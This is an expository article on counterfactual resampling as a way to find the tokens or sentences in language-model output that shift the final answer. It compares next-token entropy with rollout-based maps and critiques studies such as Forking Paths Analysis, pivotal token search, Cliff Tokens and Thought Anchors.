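# Counterfactual resampling to locate forking tokens in language model text

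## How generated text can branch, and two ways to find where

Counterfactual resampling is a method for finding the places in a language model's output that determine how the text turns out. A language model generates text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and usually picks each token partly by chance. A researcher cuts a finished text at some position, has the model regenerate the rest many times, and counts how often each ending occurs. Repeating this at successive positions shows where the odds of the endings change. At most positions the odds hardly change, but at a few they can shift from favoring one answer to favoring another. Those positions matter for deciding how far to trust a model's final answer and which parts of a text to reward in training.

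### Sampling token by token

At every step a neural network takes in the prompt plus the text so far and gives each token w in its vocabulary a score z_w, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z_w / T) / Σ_v exp(z_v / T)

A sampler then draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the sampler draws a special end token. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes generation this way to separate the network from the sampler. Only the sampler is random, so the network always produces the same probabilities for the same text.

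The number T is the temperature. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and at T = 2 roughly 47, 33 and 19. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token. Greedy decoding corresponds to this limit and always takes the most probable token, so a prompt has only one greedy continuation. Even in greedy text, another token can be almost as probable as the chosen one at some positions.

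Each token becomes part of the input for every later step, so an early draw can determine a much later one. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reasons in writing before naming the current British head of state. The answer will be Queen Elizabeth if the sampler completes "The current year is" with 2021, and King Charles if it draws 2024. By the time the model reaches the name, it puts nearly all the probability on one candidate, so anyone who looked only at the last few tokens would miss the earlier uncertainty. Text with no right or wrong answer can branch in the same way. A story in which Billy wakes up in a hotel will have little in common, after that word, with one in which he wakes up in a spaceship.

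### Two measurements

The quicker way to look for such places is to measure how unsure the model is about the next token. Next-token entropy does this with a single number per position:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, H is 0 when one token is certain, about 0.06 when two tokens split the probability 99 to 1, and 0.69 when they split it evenly. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed it for more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B generated on competition mathematics problems. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means one token was almost certain. A fifth had an entropy above 0.672, about that of a 60–40 split between two tokens. Entropy is a property of the position, not of the token sampled there, because it depends on the probabilities of all the possible tokens. The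 same word can therefore appear at a high-entropy position in one sentence and at a position with almost no entropy in another.

The slower way is to measure the ending directly, and it needs some vocabulary. The text under examination is the base path. The prompt plus the base path up to some position is a prefix. A rollout is one complete continuation that the model samples from a prefix to the end of its answer, and the outcome is whatever the researcher records about the finished text, such as its final answer or whether that answer is correct. The outcome distribution o_t gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes when the base path is in place before position t and everything from t onwards is still open. It is an average over the tokens that could come next:

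o_t = Σ_w p(w | prefix) · o_{t,w}

Here o_{t,w} is the outcome distribution after token w is placed at position t. When w is the base path's own token, o_{t,w} equals o_{t+1}. So the change from o_t to o_{t+1} is the effect of fixing that token instead of sampling it. Plotting the outcome distribution at every position gives a resampling map.

The two measurements can give different results, as in this example with invented numbers for the head-of-state question. Suppose the model writes 2021 with probability 0.4 and 2024 with probability 0.6, and the answer is Queen Elizabeth in 95 per cent of rollouts after 2021 and 5 per cent after 2024. Before the year, the chance of "Queen Elizabeth" is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41. If the base path has 2021, the chance rises to 0.95. A sentence later, the model writes "so" with probability 0.4 or "therefore" with probability 0.6, and the chance of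 "Queen Elizabeth" stays at 0.95 either way. Next-token entropy is 0.67 nats at both positions, but only the choice of year affects the answer.

*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) names the two quantities. The "fork probability" is the chance that two independent draws of the next token would differ, and it can be computed directly from the softmax probabilities. It is 0.48 at both positions in the example. The "fork consequence" is how much that difference matters to success, and estimating it requires rollouts. Entropy is a proxy for fork probability, so using it to find decisive tokens assumes that fork consequence does not vary too much between positions.

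People take a chance on entropy because it requires no extra model runs, since the network already computes the probabilities when it generates the text. For a resampling map, Bigelow and colleagues took up to ten alternative tokens at each position, each with a probability of at least 5 per cent, and sampled 30 rollouts for every one of them. This used about a million tokens per base path, which cost two dollars with GPT-3.5, and they limited themselves to 30 questions per task. Longer texts require far more tokens because both the number of positions and the length of the rollouts grow. Even with just 30 rollouts per position and no separate treatment of alternatives, resampling a 10,000-token piece of reasoning would take about 1.5 billion tokens.

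Resampling at fewer positions with fewer rollouts takes less computation, but a small number of rollouts can make chance results look like findings. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut long reasoning texts at a limited number of positions, spaced more widely as the text went on, and started with four rollouts at each. Bulut notes that a prefix with an even chance of success will produce at least three successes in four rollouts 31 per cent of the time.

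### In what sense resampling is counterfactual

The word "counterfactual" is used a little loosely here. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. Association means noticing patterns in data. Intervention means changing something and observing what tends to follow. A counterfactual is what would have happened on one particular occasion if one thing had been different and everything else, including chance, had stayed the same. Resampling is an intervention, because the researcher changes a token or samples it again, and the sampler then makes fresh random draws for everything that follows.

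To hold the luck fixed, one needs a sampler whose luck can be written down. The Gumbel-max trick supplies one. For each token w in the vocabulary the sampler draws a random number U_w from a particular bell-like, lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and then picks the token with the largest sum:

next token = argmax_w [ log p(w) + U_w ]

This rule selects tokens with exactly the probabilities p(w), so the model's behaviour doesn't change. But because the noise is now separate from the probabilities, a researcher can edit the text and reuse the same noise with the new probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues do this by saving the state of the random number generator. Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer noise that could have produced an existing text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing by recording the noise, changing the model's input and generating again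 with the same noise.

Chatzi and colleagues show the difference with a short story about a Captain Lyra, who reaches a golden island and ends up with nothing. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new noise, the story drifted from the original within a few tokens. With the original noise, it matched the first version word for word for a while, but then Maeve got her lost love back. They also replaced random tokens in two small models' answers to 2,000 user prompts. On average, text regenerated with the original noise stayed closer to the original answer than text regenerated with new noise.

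So with one particular set of random draws, changing only the captain's name turned a sad ending into a happy one. This answers the strict question, "What would this text have been?", but it doesn't show whether captains called Maeve generally fare better than captains called Lyra. Answering that requires generating many stories about each, with fresh randomness every time, and counting the endings. Resampling does this to measure how a token changes the chances of each outcome. This is more useful for anyone who wants to know where a model's answers come from, rather than why one answer came out as it did.

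The strict question is also difficult because, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, different causal models of the sampler can give the same results for every intervention but different answers about what would have happened on a given occasion. Unlike resampling, answering the question therefore requires an assumption about how the sampler works internally, which no amount of output can test.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) examines a related score for the steps of an AI agent. The score is calculated by resampling a step with fresh noise, averaging the results, and subtracting the result of the actual run. A step that does nothing can get a large score because the fresh noise also re-rolls every later decision. Replaying the original noise gives such a step a score of exactly zero. A resampling map avoids the problem differently, because o_t and o_{t+1} are both averages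 over fresh randomness. For a token with no effect, the two are equal apart from the error due to a finite number of rollouts.

### An older use of the same estimate

Researchers used the share of rollouts that succeed for other purposes before anyone mapped a text with it. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used it to label the steps of mathematical solutions without human graders. A model completed the solution eight times from each step, and they labelled the step by how many completions reached the right answer, or by whether any did. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the number of rollouts needed by using a binary search to find the first error, and collected over 1.5 million labels. The estimate was disappointing as a way to detect errors. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues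 (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that a model trained on 860,000 solutions labelled this way scored 40.1 at locating mistakes, against 56.5 for one trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples. Rollouts measure the chance of success from a step, not whether the step is correct, and a model can recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a right one. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, stress that the labels also depend on which model writes the completions. Neither objection has much force when the aim is to locate the turning points of a text, because that requires measuring this particular model's chances from this particular prefix.

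### Why training made the question pressing

Much of the recent interest comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training method named in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less so. The check produces only one result per attempt, though an attempt may run to thousands of tokens. In the common variants every token receives the same credit, so the deduction that solved the problem gets no more than the filler around it. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) identifies this as the method's central limitation, and Zhao and colleagues call the division of credit the central open problem of RLVR.

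Rollouts from every prefix would show which tokens deserve credit for the outcome, but most training runs already use too much compute to add them. Entropy requires no extra rollouts because it can be calculated from the probabilities the model already produces. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and did as well as or better than when they trained on all tokens. This made entropy a popular way to identify the tokens that matter.

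### Two meanings of "forking token"

The literature uses "forking token" in two senses. Bigelow and colleagues call a token a forking token if exchanging it for another probable token leads to a very different outcome. Wang and colleagues use the term for tokens with high entropy, because these often open up different lines of reasoning. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) follows Bigelow and colleagues, and one of its forks is a comma after which a small model fails to count the host of a birthday party. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, uses "fork tokens" to mean high-entropy tokens.

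Using one name for both assumes the answer to the question at issue. Below, a token or sentence is a fork if replacing it with a likely alternative substantially shifts the outcome distribution. A high-entropy token is one the model generates where next-token entropy is high, whatever its source calls it. Some high-entropy tokens are forks, such as 2021 in the example above, but others are not, such as "so" where the model could have written "therefore".

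Researchers disagree about how many tokens are forking tokens and what size of unit to look for. Bigelow and colleagues hold that a single token can determine a text's outcome, and built Forking Paths Analysis to show it. Other researchers think a token is too small a unit and resample whole sentences. Wang and colleagues, and much of the later work on RLVR, treat entropy as a good enough sign of a fork, which would make most rollouts unnecessary. Critics reply that entropy measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, and that only rollouts measure how much the outcome depends on that token.

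## The case that single tokens decide the outcome

Bigelow and colleagues' Forking Tokens Hypothesis is that some single tokens are forks, where replacing the token with another likely one would lead to a different outcome. Unlikely alternatives don't count. Typing "coconut" after "Billy woke up in a" would change the course of a story, but the model would almost never produce that word itself, so the result would reveal little about the texts it does produce. The hypothesis only asserts that forking tokens exist, so it would be true even if most texts had none.

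Forks at unremarkable words would be a more interesting finding than forks at a year or a name, which everyone expects can change an answer. If the choice between "a" and "the" decides whether Billy's story becomes science fiction, the model probably has no settled ending when it starts the sentence. Bigelow and colleagues compare this with a person who says "hole" instead of "hotel". A language model might change the story to fit the slip, which a person is unlikely to do.

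### From one text to a map

Forking Paths Analysis starts from a greedy base path, and the researchers record the probabilities of the top tokens at every position. They then append each of the likely tokens to the prefix in turn and sample 30 rollouts from there. A second language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads the rollouts and extracts their final answers. Each answer becomes a list of zeros with a single 1, so B on a question with four options is (0, 1, 0, 0). If R(s) is the list for rollout s, the printed formula for the outcome distribution after token w is:

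o_{t,w} = Σ_s p(s | prefix, w) · R(s)

Averaging over the possible next tokens then gives o_t. The formula for o_{t,w} weights each continuation s by its probability. This would give the exact expected value if s ran over every possible continuation, but s runs over rollouts sampled from the model, where likely continuations already appear more often, so the formula counts their probability twice.

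Suppose that after some token, half the probability lies on one sentence that ends in answer A, and the other half is spread over 50 sentences, at 1 per cent each, that all end in B. Thirty rollouts will produce about 15 As and 15 Bs, so a simple count gives the right result. The printed formula also weights each rollout by its probability, so the As add up to 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 and the Bs to 15 × 0.01 = 0.15, giving A 98 per cent of the total. Longer rollouts make the distortion worse. If the tokens of one 200-token rollout have a typical probability of 90 per cent and those of another 88 per cent, the first gets about 90 times the weight of the second. The weights are also tiny, so o_t can't sum to 1 without rescaling, and the December 2024 text doesn't describe any.

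*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, suggests that the method needs simple counts. It repeats the verbal description of the weighting, but it calculates the sampling error by treating the answers after each token as a multinomial count, meaning independent draws with equal weight, and using only the next-token probabilities as weights. The noise measured in the paper's maps matched this assumption to within 2 per cent. That is good evidence about how the 2026 maps were computed, and weaker evidence about the 2024 ones.

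### Looking for breaks in the map

A map has one line for every possible answer, and there are few statistical tools for finding breaks in many lines at once. Bigelow and colleagues therefore reduce the map to one number per position, the distance between the current outcome distribution and the one at the start:

y_t = √( Σ_k (o_{t,k} − o_{0,k})² )

Here k indexes the possible answers. In the head-of-state example, a greedy base path would take 2024, the more probable year, and the chance of "Queen Elizabeth" would fall from 0.41 to 0.05. If no earlier token has changed the answer probabilities, y_t jumps from 0 to 0.51.

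This simplification loses information because a distance has no direction. Suppose three answers start out equally likely, the odds then shift entirely to A, and later they flip entirely to B. The distance from the start is 0.82 in both cases, so y_t does not change after the flip, even though the flip is the largest shift in the odds.

A change-point model then cuts the series y_t into segments and fits a straight line to each:

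y_t = β_i · t + δ_i + noise

The slope β_i allows for slow drift within segment i, and a sudden change appears as a break between one line and the next. The model does not fix the number of breaks in advance. A program called BEAST, originally written for satellite data, samples many possible segmentations, drawing those that fit the series well more often. The share of draws with a break at position t gives the probability of a change point there, and the share with no breaks gives the probability that the text has no change point.

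Bigelow and colleagues count a text as having a change point if the probability of at least one break is more than nine times the probability of none, which means a break is more than 90 per cent likely. They call this ratio a Bayes factor, but it is the posterior odds. The two are equal only if the model's prior gives both possibilities the same probability.

This test detects a rapid shift, which doesn't quite establish that a single token is responsible. In some of the algebra problems Bigelow and colleagues examined, the shift happened over several tokens.

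### Counting the turns not taken

The first test follows the base path, so it can overlook an alternative that would have changed everything if the sampler had picked it. The second test looks for these alternatives. At each position it compares the outcome distribution after every alternative w with the one after the base path's own token w*, and adds up the probabilities of the alternatives that make a big difference:

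h(t) = Σ_w p(w | prefix) · 1[ distance(o_{t,w}, o_{t,w*}) > ε ]

The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Bigelow and colleagues set ε to a strict 0.6 for their main results. If the odds between two answers are even after the base path's token, an alternative token counts only if it shifts them beyond about 92 to 8. In the head-of-state example, the distance between the distributions after 2021 and after 2024 is 1.27, so 2021 counts and h is 0.4 at that position.

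The quantity h is called a hazard, a term from survival analysis, where it means the chance of dying in a given period for someone who has lived until then. The chance of surviving several periods is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

Small hazards add up. With h = 0.02 at each of 50 tokens, survival falls to 0.98^50, or about 0.36.

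The December 2024 version gives a different formula, S(t) = 1 − ∏ h(t'). With the same numbers, this equals 1 − 0.02^50, which is indistinguishable from 1. It also can never fall as the text goes on, whereas the survival curves that Bigelow and colleagues plot do fall, some steeply. So they almost certainly calculated survival in the standard way and only wrote the formula down incorrectly.

### Results for GPT-3.5

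All the 2024 results come from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023 that is far behind current ones. It wrote a short paragraph of reasoning before each answer, except in the story task. Running the seven tasks cost around 500 dollars in total.

| Task | What the model had to do | Texts with a change point | Mean survival at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
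| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Solve maths problems with open answers | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions by chaining several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

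On average across the tasks, 29 per cent of the texts had at least one change point. This supports the hypothesis as stated, which only requires that forks exist. Where the change point model detected no change, it was usually because GPT-3.5 favoured the same answer throughout.

The highest figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because in many of the LastLetter texts the outcome stays open until the model spells out the answer. A change point in such a text marks the place where the model writes its answer, not an earlier step in the reasoning. AQuA and MMLU also had many change points close to the end. In one physics question, whose correct answer is 8.9 m/s², GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out at 8.9 but then gave the result as 9.8, the familiar figure for gravity on Earth. A single token decided that answer only because it was the answer's first digit, where the model put 54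 per cent on 9 and 29 per cent on 8.

A HotpotQA text better supports the idea that forks occur within the reasoning. The question involves an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer is Robin Tunney, which is also the leading answer for the first part of the text. At token 34 the model has to name the actress and writes "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. From then on, nearly every rollout ends in "Mia Sara". Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" leads to a completely different outcome distribution.

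Ordinary ways of measuring a model's confidence miss this. When Bigelow and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 at the end of the text how sure it was, it reported close to 100 per cent confidence in Mia Sara. When they had it answer the question 300 times from scratch, Robin Tunney was the most common answer. The map connects the two results by showing where in the text the odds changed.

Resampling shows that the answer was not yet fixed as Mia Sara before token 34. The network's probabilities depend only on the prefix, so an answer that was already fixed but not yet written would appear in every rollout from that point. Some of the rollouts gave Robin Tunney instead.

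Some of the strangest forks are punctuation marks. In a GSM8k problem about electricity use, where the answer should be 21, the change points fall on two opening brackets that introduce unnecessary details such as "(kWh)". At the second one, after the words "weekly consumption", the leading answer is 3,528 if the next token is the bracket and 504 if it is "by". Both are wrong, and the correct answer, which led at the start, has disappeared from the map by then. Since 504 is 21 × 24 and 3,528 is 504 × 7, the model seems to have multiplied by the hours in a day and, after the bracket, also by the days in a week. The bracket means nothing, but it starts a phrasing that tends to lead to another multiplication. Bigelow and colleagues mention another surprising fork, a space in place of a colon, in the abstract of the version for ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

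### Why the two tests disagree

Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of change points in a text and its survival, although one might expect texts with more change points to have lower survival. They conclude that the two tests detect different forks.

Because o_t weights each alternative by its probability, an alternative with a 2 per cent chance can't move any answer's share by more than 2 percentage points, however different the text that follows it. Change-point detection will never pick up a shift that small. It responds to a few likely alternatives with a large effect. Survival analysis can respond to a large number of unlikely ones, since a hundred positions with a hazard of 2 per cent each bring survival down to 0.13, the lowest mean in the table.

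Bigelow and colleagues infer from the survival figures that a text may have little chance of being generated without a major shift in its outcome distribution. CoinFlip makes that hard to accept, because its mean survival is only 0.20 even though most of its maps are flat. In those flat maps the answer is practically certain from the first token, so nearly all fresh answers to the same question would end the same way.

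The product formula is at least part of the explanation. When a sampler picks a different but harmless word, it leaves the base path, and the tokens that follow have different hazards. The formula still multiplies the hazards of the base path, as if the sampler had returned to it. Low survival therefore means that one particular text has many points where a different token could change the outcome. It doesn't measure how often the model would end up with a different answer, which the outcome distribution at the start gives directly.

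Bigelow and colleagues also checked whether change points tend to fall on tokens the language model was unlikely to write, and found hardly any relation. They had to tune the change-point model because it tended to place breaks in nearly flat series.

### The same maps with more rollouts

With only 30 rollouts per alternative, a map is jagged everywhere, and it is hard to tell a fork from sampling noise. In their 2026 follow-up, Bigelow and colleagues mapped the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to 100 multiple-choice questions. They used 200 rollouts for every alternative at every token, and 1,000 on two of the questions. Most of the jaggedness disappeared as the number of rollouts grew, leaving long stretches in which the odds stayed level or drifted slowly, with a few sharp steps between them.

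Total variation distance measures each step by the share of probability that moves from some answers to others. In 35 questions at least one step moved more than 15 per cent of the probability, and in 21 at least one moved more than 20 per cent.

This confirms the hypothesis on a second model with much better data. The smooth curves also show that almost all tokens make almost no difference to the outcome, and that much of the chaos reported in 2024 came from taking too few samples. Bigelow and colleagues had described GPT-3.5's uncertainty as far more chaotic than its confident answers suggested, and wrote that models are often only one token away from a very different output. The follow-up still covers only short answers, of at most 400 further tokens for this model.

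### Searching instead of mapping

If only a few tokens matter, resampling at every position wastes most of the effort. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Aneja and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) describe pivotal token search, which finds these tokens with less computation. They wanted the tokens as training material for Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters. A program judges each answer a success or failure by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests on code. A token is pivotal if adding it raises or lowers the chance of success by at least a set amount.

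The search begins with the whole text and uses rollouts to estimate the chance of success at both ends. If the two estimates differ by less than the gap, it discards the text. Otherwise it cuts the text in two and repeats this on each part until only single tokens are left.

Take an invented text of eight tokens and a gap of 0.2. The chance of success is 0.30 before the first token, and after the eight tokens it is 0.30, 0.32, 0.31, 0.31, 0.33, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70. The search proceeds as follows:

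1. The ends of the text stand at 0.30 and 0.70, so the search cuts it in the middle, where the chance is 0.31.
2. The first half goes from 0.30 to 0.31, and the search discards it. The second half goes from 0.31 to 0.70, so the search cuts it after the sixth token, at 0.72.
3. Tokens seven and eight go from 0.72 to 0.70, and the search discards them. Tokens five and six go from 0.31 to 0.72, so it separates them.
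4. The fifth token changes the chance by 0.02 and the sixth by 0.39. The sixth is pivotal.

This takes estimates at five places instead of nine. The saving grows with the length of the text. Finding a single pivotal token among a thousand takes about 12 estimates instead of 1,001. Unlike Luo and colleagues' binary search for the first wrong step, pivotal token search locates individual tokens and looks for changes in both directions.

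The search can miss pivotal tokens. If one token raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7 and a later one lowers it back to 0.3, the chance is the same at both ends of the stretch, so the search discards both tokens. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the search finds every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves more or less steadily in one direction. With exact probabilities, the search would find only pivotal tokens, as they also write, but when the probabilities are estimated from a limited number of rollouts, an unlucky sample can make an ordinary token look pivotal.

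Their illustration doesn't have this problem, because they resampled 529 times at every token. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was solving a competition maths problem with an initial 0.31 chance of success. It wrote "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, instead of the most likely token, "product", which had 0.66, and success became likely. Soon afterwards it wrote the letter "a", which had a probability of only 0.12, and much of the gain was lost. Each token changed the chance of success by at least 0.2, and the error on such a difference is about 0.03. Many other tokens in the same solution were just as improbable but had little effect.

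Abdin and colleagues also found that pivotal tokens often aren't mistakes. In one solution, the model could either cross-multiply an equation or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are correct, but this model was more likely to reach the right answer by cross-multiplying.

This evidence doesn't show how common pivotal tokens are. Abdin and colleagues searched only questions that the model answered correctly 20 to 80 per cent of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions.

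### Testing every token for a drop

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, provide the largest test so far. They took seven open models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and had each solve 230 maths problems once, which gave 1,610 texts. They then sampled 64 rollouts after every token, at a cost of 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors. They were looking for tokens at which the chance of success falls sharply, which they call cliff tokens. The estimated fall has to exceed 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error:

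drop > 0.1 + 1.645 · SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between two neighbouring estimates. In practice, the drop must exceed a threshold between 0.18 and 0.24, depending on how close the estimates are to 50 per cent.

They found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of the texts, so more than three quarters of the texts had none. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the prime factors of 1,092, which are 2, 2, 3, 7 and 13. It wrote a 7 in place of the 3. The model could still get the problem right before that token, but most rollouts failed after it.

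To check that the tokens really matter, Ko and colleagues took the wrong answers that contained a cliff token and sampled new rollouts from just before and just after the first one. They needed new rollouts because some of the largest drops in noisy estimates are large by luck and shrink when measured again. A clear difference remained. For Llama-3.1-8B on school-level problems, 60 per cent of new attempts succeeded from just before the cliff token, and 23 per cent from just after it. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved every problem at least once from just before the token, and an average of 86 per cent of them from just after it.

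This is the best evidence that a single token can greatly reduce the chance of success, but the total of 709 cliff tokens is too high. Ko and colleagues report that the model gave about 29 per cent of them a probability of more than 99 per cent. The chance of success before a token is an average over all the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A token with more than 99 per cent of the weight can therefore lower that chance by one percentage point at most, so an estimated drop of 18 points or more must come from sampling error or some quirk of the set-up. Ko and colleagues compared neighbouring estimates at every token of 1,610 texts, which is enough comparisons for even rare errors to add many false cliff tokens to the total.

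The count also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising the base figure from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the number of cliff tokens from 709 to 202, and raising it to 0.4 leaves 80. Each of those 80 tokens cut the estimated chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, but at most 5 per cent of the texts contain one.

A cliff token doesn't determine the result either. Of the texts that had one, 32 per cent still reached the correct answer. On one competition problem, Qwen3-4B's chance of success fell from 69 to 34 per cent at one token, and later from 44 to 16 per cent at another. It then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic, and its chance of success rose to 80 per cent. Neither token was the miscalculation, which was the number 443. Some failures have no cliff. On 30 competition problems that Llama-3.2-1B got wrong, its chance of success never rose above 5 per cent, so it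 could not fall far.

### Three maps of a reasoning model

The models in these experiments mostly wrote short solutions. Newer reasoning models think at length before they answer, and mapping such a text token by token takes so much compute that few people have tried. In an informal experiment from 2026, one researcher mapped parts of three texts by Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. The researcher first resampled about every 100 tokens, then hand-picked passages that looked interesting and mapped them with 20 rollouts per token. All three texts end in the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. With 20 rollouts, an estimate near 50 per cent can easily be 20 points off, but the shifts persisted over many tokens, so they are unlikely to be due to luck.

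In an anatomy question, the model's chance of success rises from about 30 to about 80 per cent when it writes that something lies "anterior and lateral to this muscle". It had given the token "anterior" a probability of only 14 per cent. In another text, the model discusses some of the options with little effect on its chance of success, then abruptly names option H, which raises the chance from about 30 per cent to between 80 and 100. As in the LastLetter texts, the change comes when the model writes down an answer, but here the model is in the middle of its reasoning and could still have switched to another answer.

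The remaining text is about whether ancient animals were local to the place where people found them. At first the model succeeds in 5 to 15 per cent of rollouts. This rises to between 30 and 50 per cent once it mentions a study of isotopes in the animals' teeth, and to nearly 100 per cent once it gives the study's conclusion that the animals came from elsewhere. Each rise coincides with a whole statement, which is several tokens long.

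## The case for resampling sentences instead of tokens

If the odds change when a model completes a statement, it may be enough to resample whole statements. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue for doing this with reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. They consider the token too small a unit for a text of several thousand tokens. A sentence is more coherent and often matches one step of the reasoning, whereas a paragraph can mix several steps. They call a sentence a "thought anchor" if it has an outsized influence on the reasoning after it.

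Resampling at sentences also takes much less compute. The traces in their main experiment average 4,208 tokens and only 144 sentences, or about 29 tokens per sentence. Suppose a researcher samples 100 rollouts at every position, and the average rollout is half as long as the trace. Mapping one trace then takes about 30 million tokens if the positions are sentences, and nearly 900 million if they are tokens.

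Bogdan and Macar describe their resampling as close to Forking Paths Analysis, except that they resample sentences instead of tokens and study reasoning models. They think the kind of model matters because reasoning models are more likely to go back and fix their mistakes, so different tokens and sentences may affect the answer. They also suspect that reasoning models organize their text around plans more than other models do, but say they have no evidence for this yet. Researchers can also sort sentences by what they do, such as planning or calculating, which is hard to do with a token that is only a comma or half a word.

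The point about self-correction is plausible, but it doesn't show that single tokens stop mattering. In *Token Level Forking Paths in Reasoning Traces*, the informal experiment with three maps of a reasoning model, shifts that occurred within a few words lasted for many tokens. The better reasons for using sentences are that resampling them takes less compute and that they can be sorted into categories. The online summary of *Thought Anchors* calls the sentence only a reasonable starting point. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* gives some indirect support for working with complete steps, because models located their own errors more reliably when prompted to reason in separate, coherent thoughts.

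### Measuring the effect of a sentence

To measure a sentence S, Bogdan and colleagues sample 100 rollouts from the prefix that stops just before it and 100 from the prefix that includes it. The rollouts that start before S write some other sentence, T, in its place and continue from there. The researchers then compare the two sets of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) )

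P(a) is the share of rollouts without S that end in answer a, and Q(a) is the share with S. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose 30 per cent of rollouts are correct without the sentence and 80 per cent with it, and all the others give the same wrong answer. The divergence is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2), or 0.58 with natural logarithms. A sentence that lowers the share from 80 to 30 per cent scores 0.53, so the score alone can't be used to tell whether a sentence helped or did harm. The divergence is also infinite if an answer turns up without the sentence but never with it. That can easily happen in 100 rollouts, so the calculation needs a correction, such as adding a small amount to every count.

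A simple comparison of this kind can understate the effect of S if the model nearly always writes much the same sentence at that point, because most of the rollouts "without" S then contain a paraphrase of it. Suppose 80 of the 100 replacements mean the same as S and lead to the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, while the other 20 mean something else and lead to it 30 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is then 70 per cent, and the divergence from the rollouts with S is only 0.03.

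Bogdan and colleagues therefore discard the paraphrases. An embedding model, a small network that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, turns S and T into lists a and b. Their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 if the lists point in the same direction. The researchers keep only replacements with a similarity below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and replacement in their data. Counterfactual importance is the divergence that remains:

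importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T unlike S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

In the example, the filtered figure is 0.58, about 20 times the unfiltered one. An appendix suggests that the unfiltered measure may overrate sentences that the model keeps paraphrasing. Apart from sampling error, this could happen only if the paraphrases led to different answers than the original did.

The filter leaves fewer rollouts, which makes the estimate noisier. With a success rate of 30 per cent, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for 100 rollouts, 10 points for 20 and 20 points for five. Bogdan and colleagues warn about sentences with fewer than about ten dissimilar replacements. The noise also pushes the scores upwards, because a KL divergence can't be negative and any chance difference counts as importance. If a question has two possible answers, a sentence with no effect would score about 0.01 on average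 with 100 replacements but about 0.1 with five.

Filtering also changes what the number measures. A step on a resampling map measures how much the odds change when the model writes this sentence, so it is small if the model would have written something similar anyway. Counterfactual importance measures how much the odds differ if the model writes something else, however rarely that happens. In *CreditFilter*'s terms, it measures fork consequence but not fork probability. A sentence can have high counterfactual importance without being a fork, because a fork needs a likely alternative.

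### Planning and calculating

The main experiment uses R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Bogdan and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and selected ten problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, 20 in all. They ignored sentences after the point where more than 98 per cent of rollouts gave the same answer.

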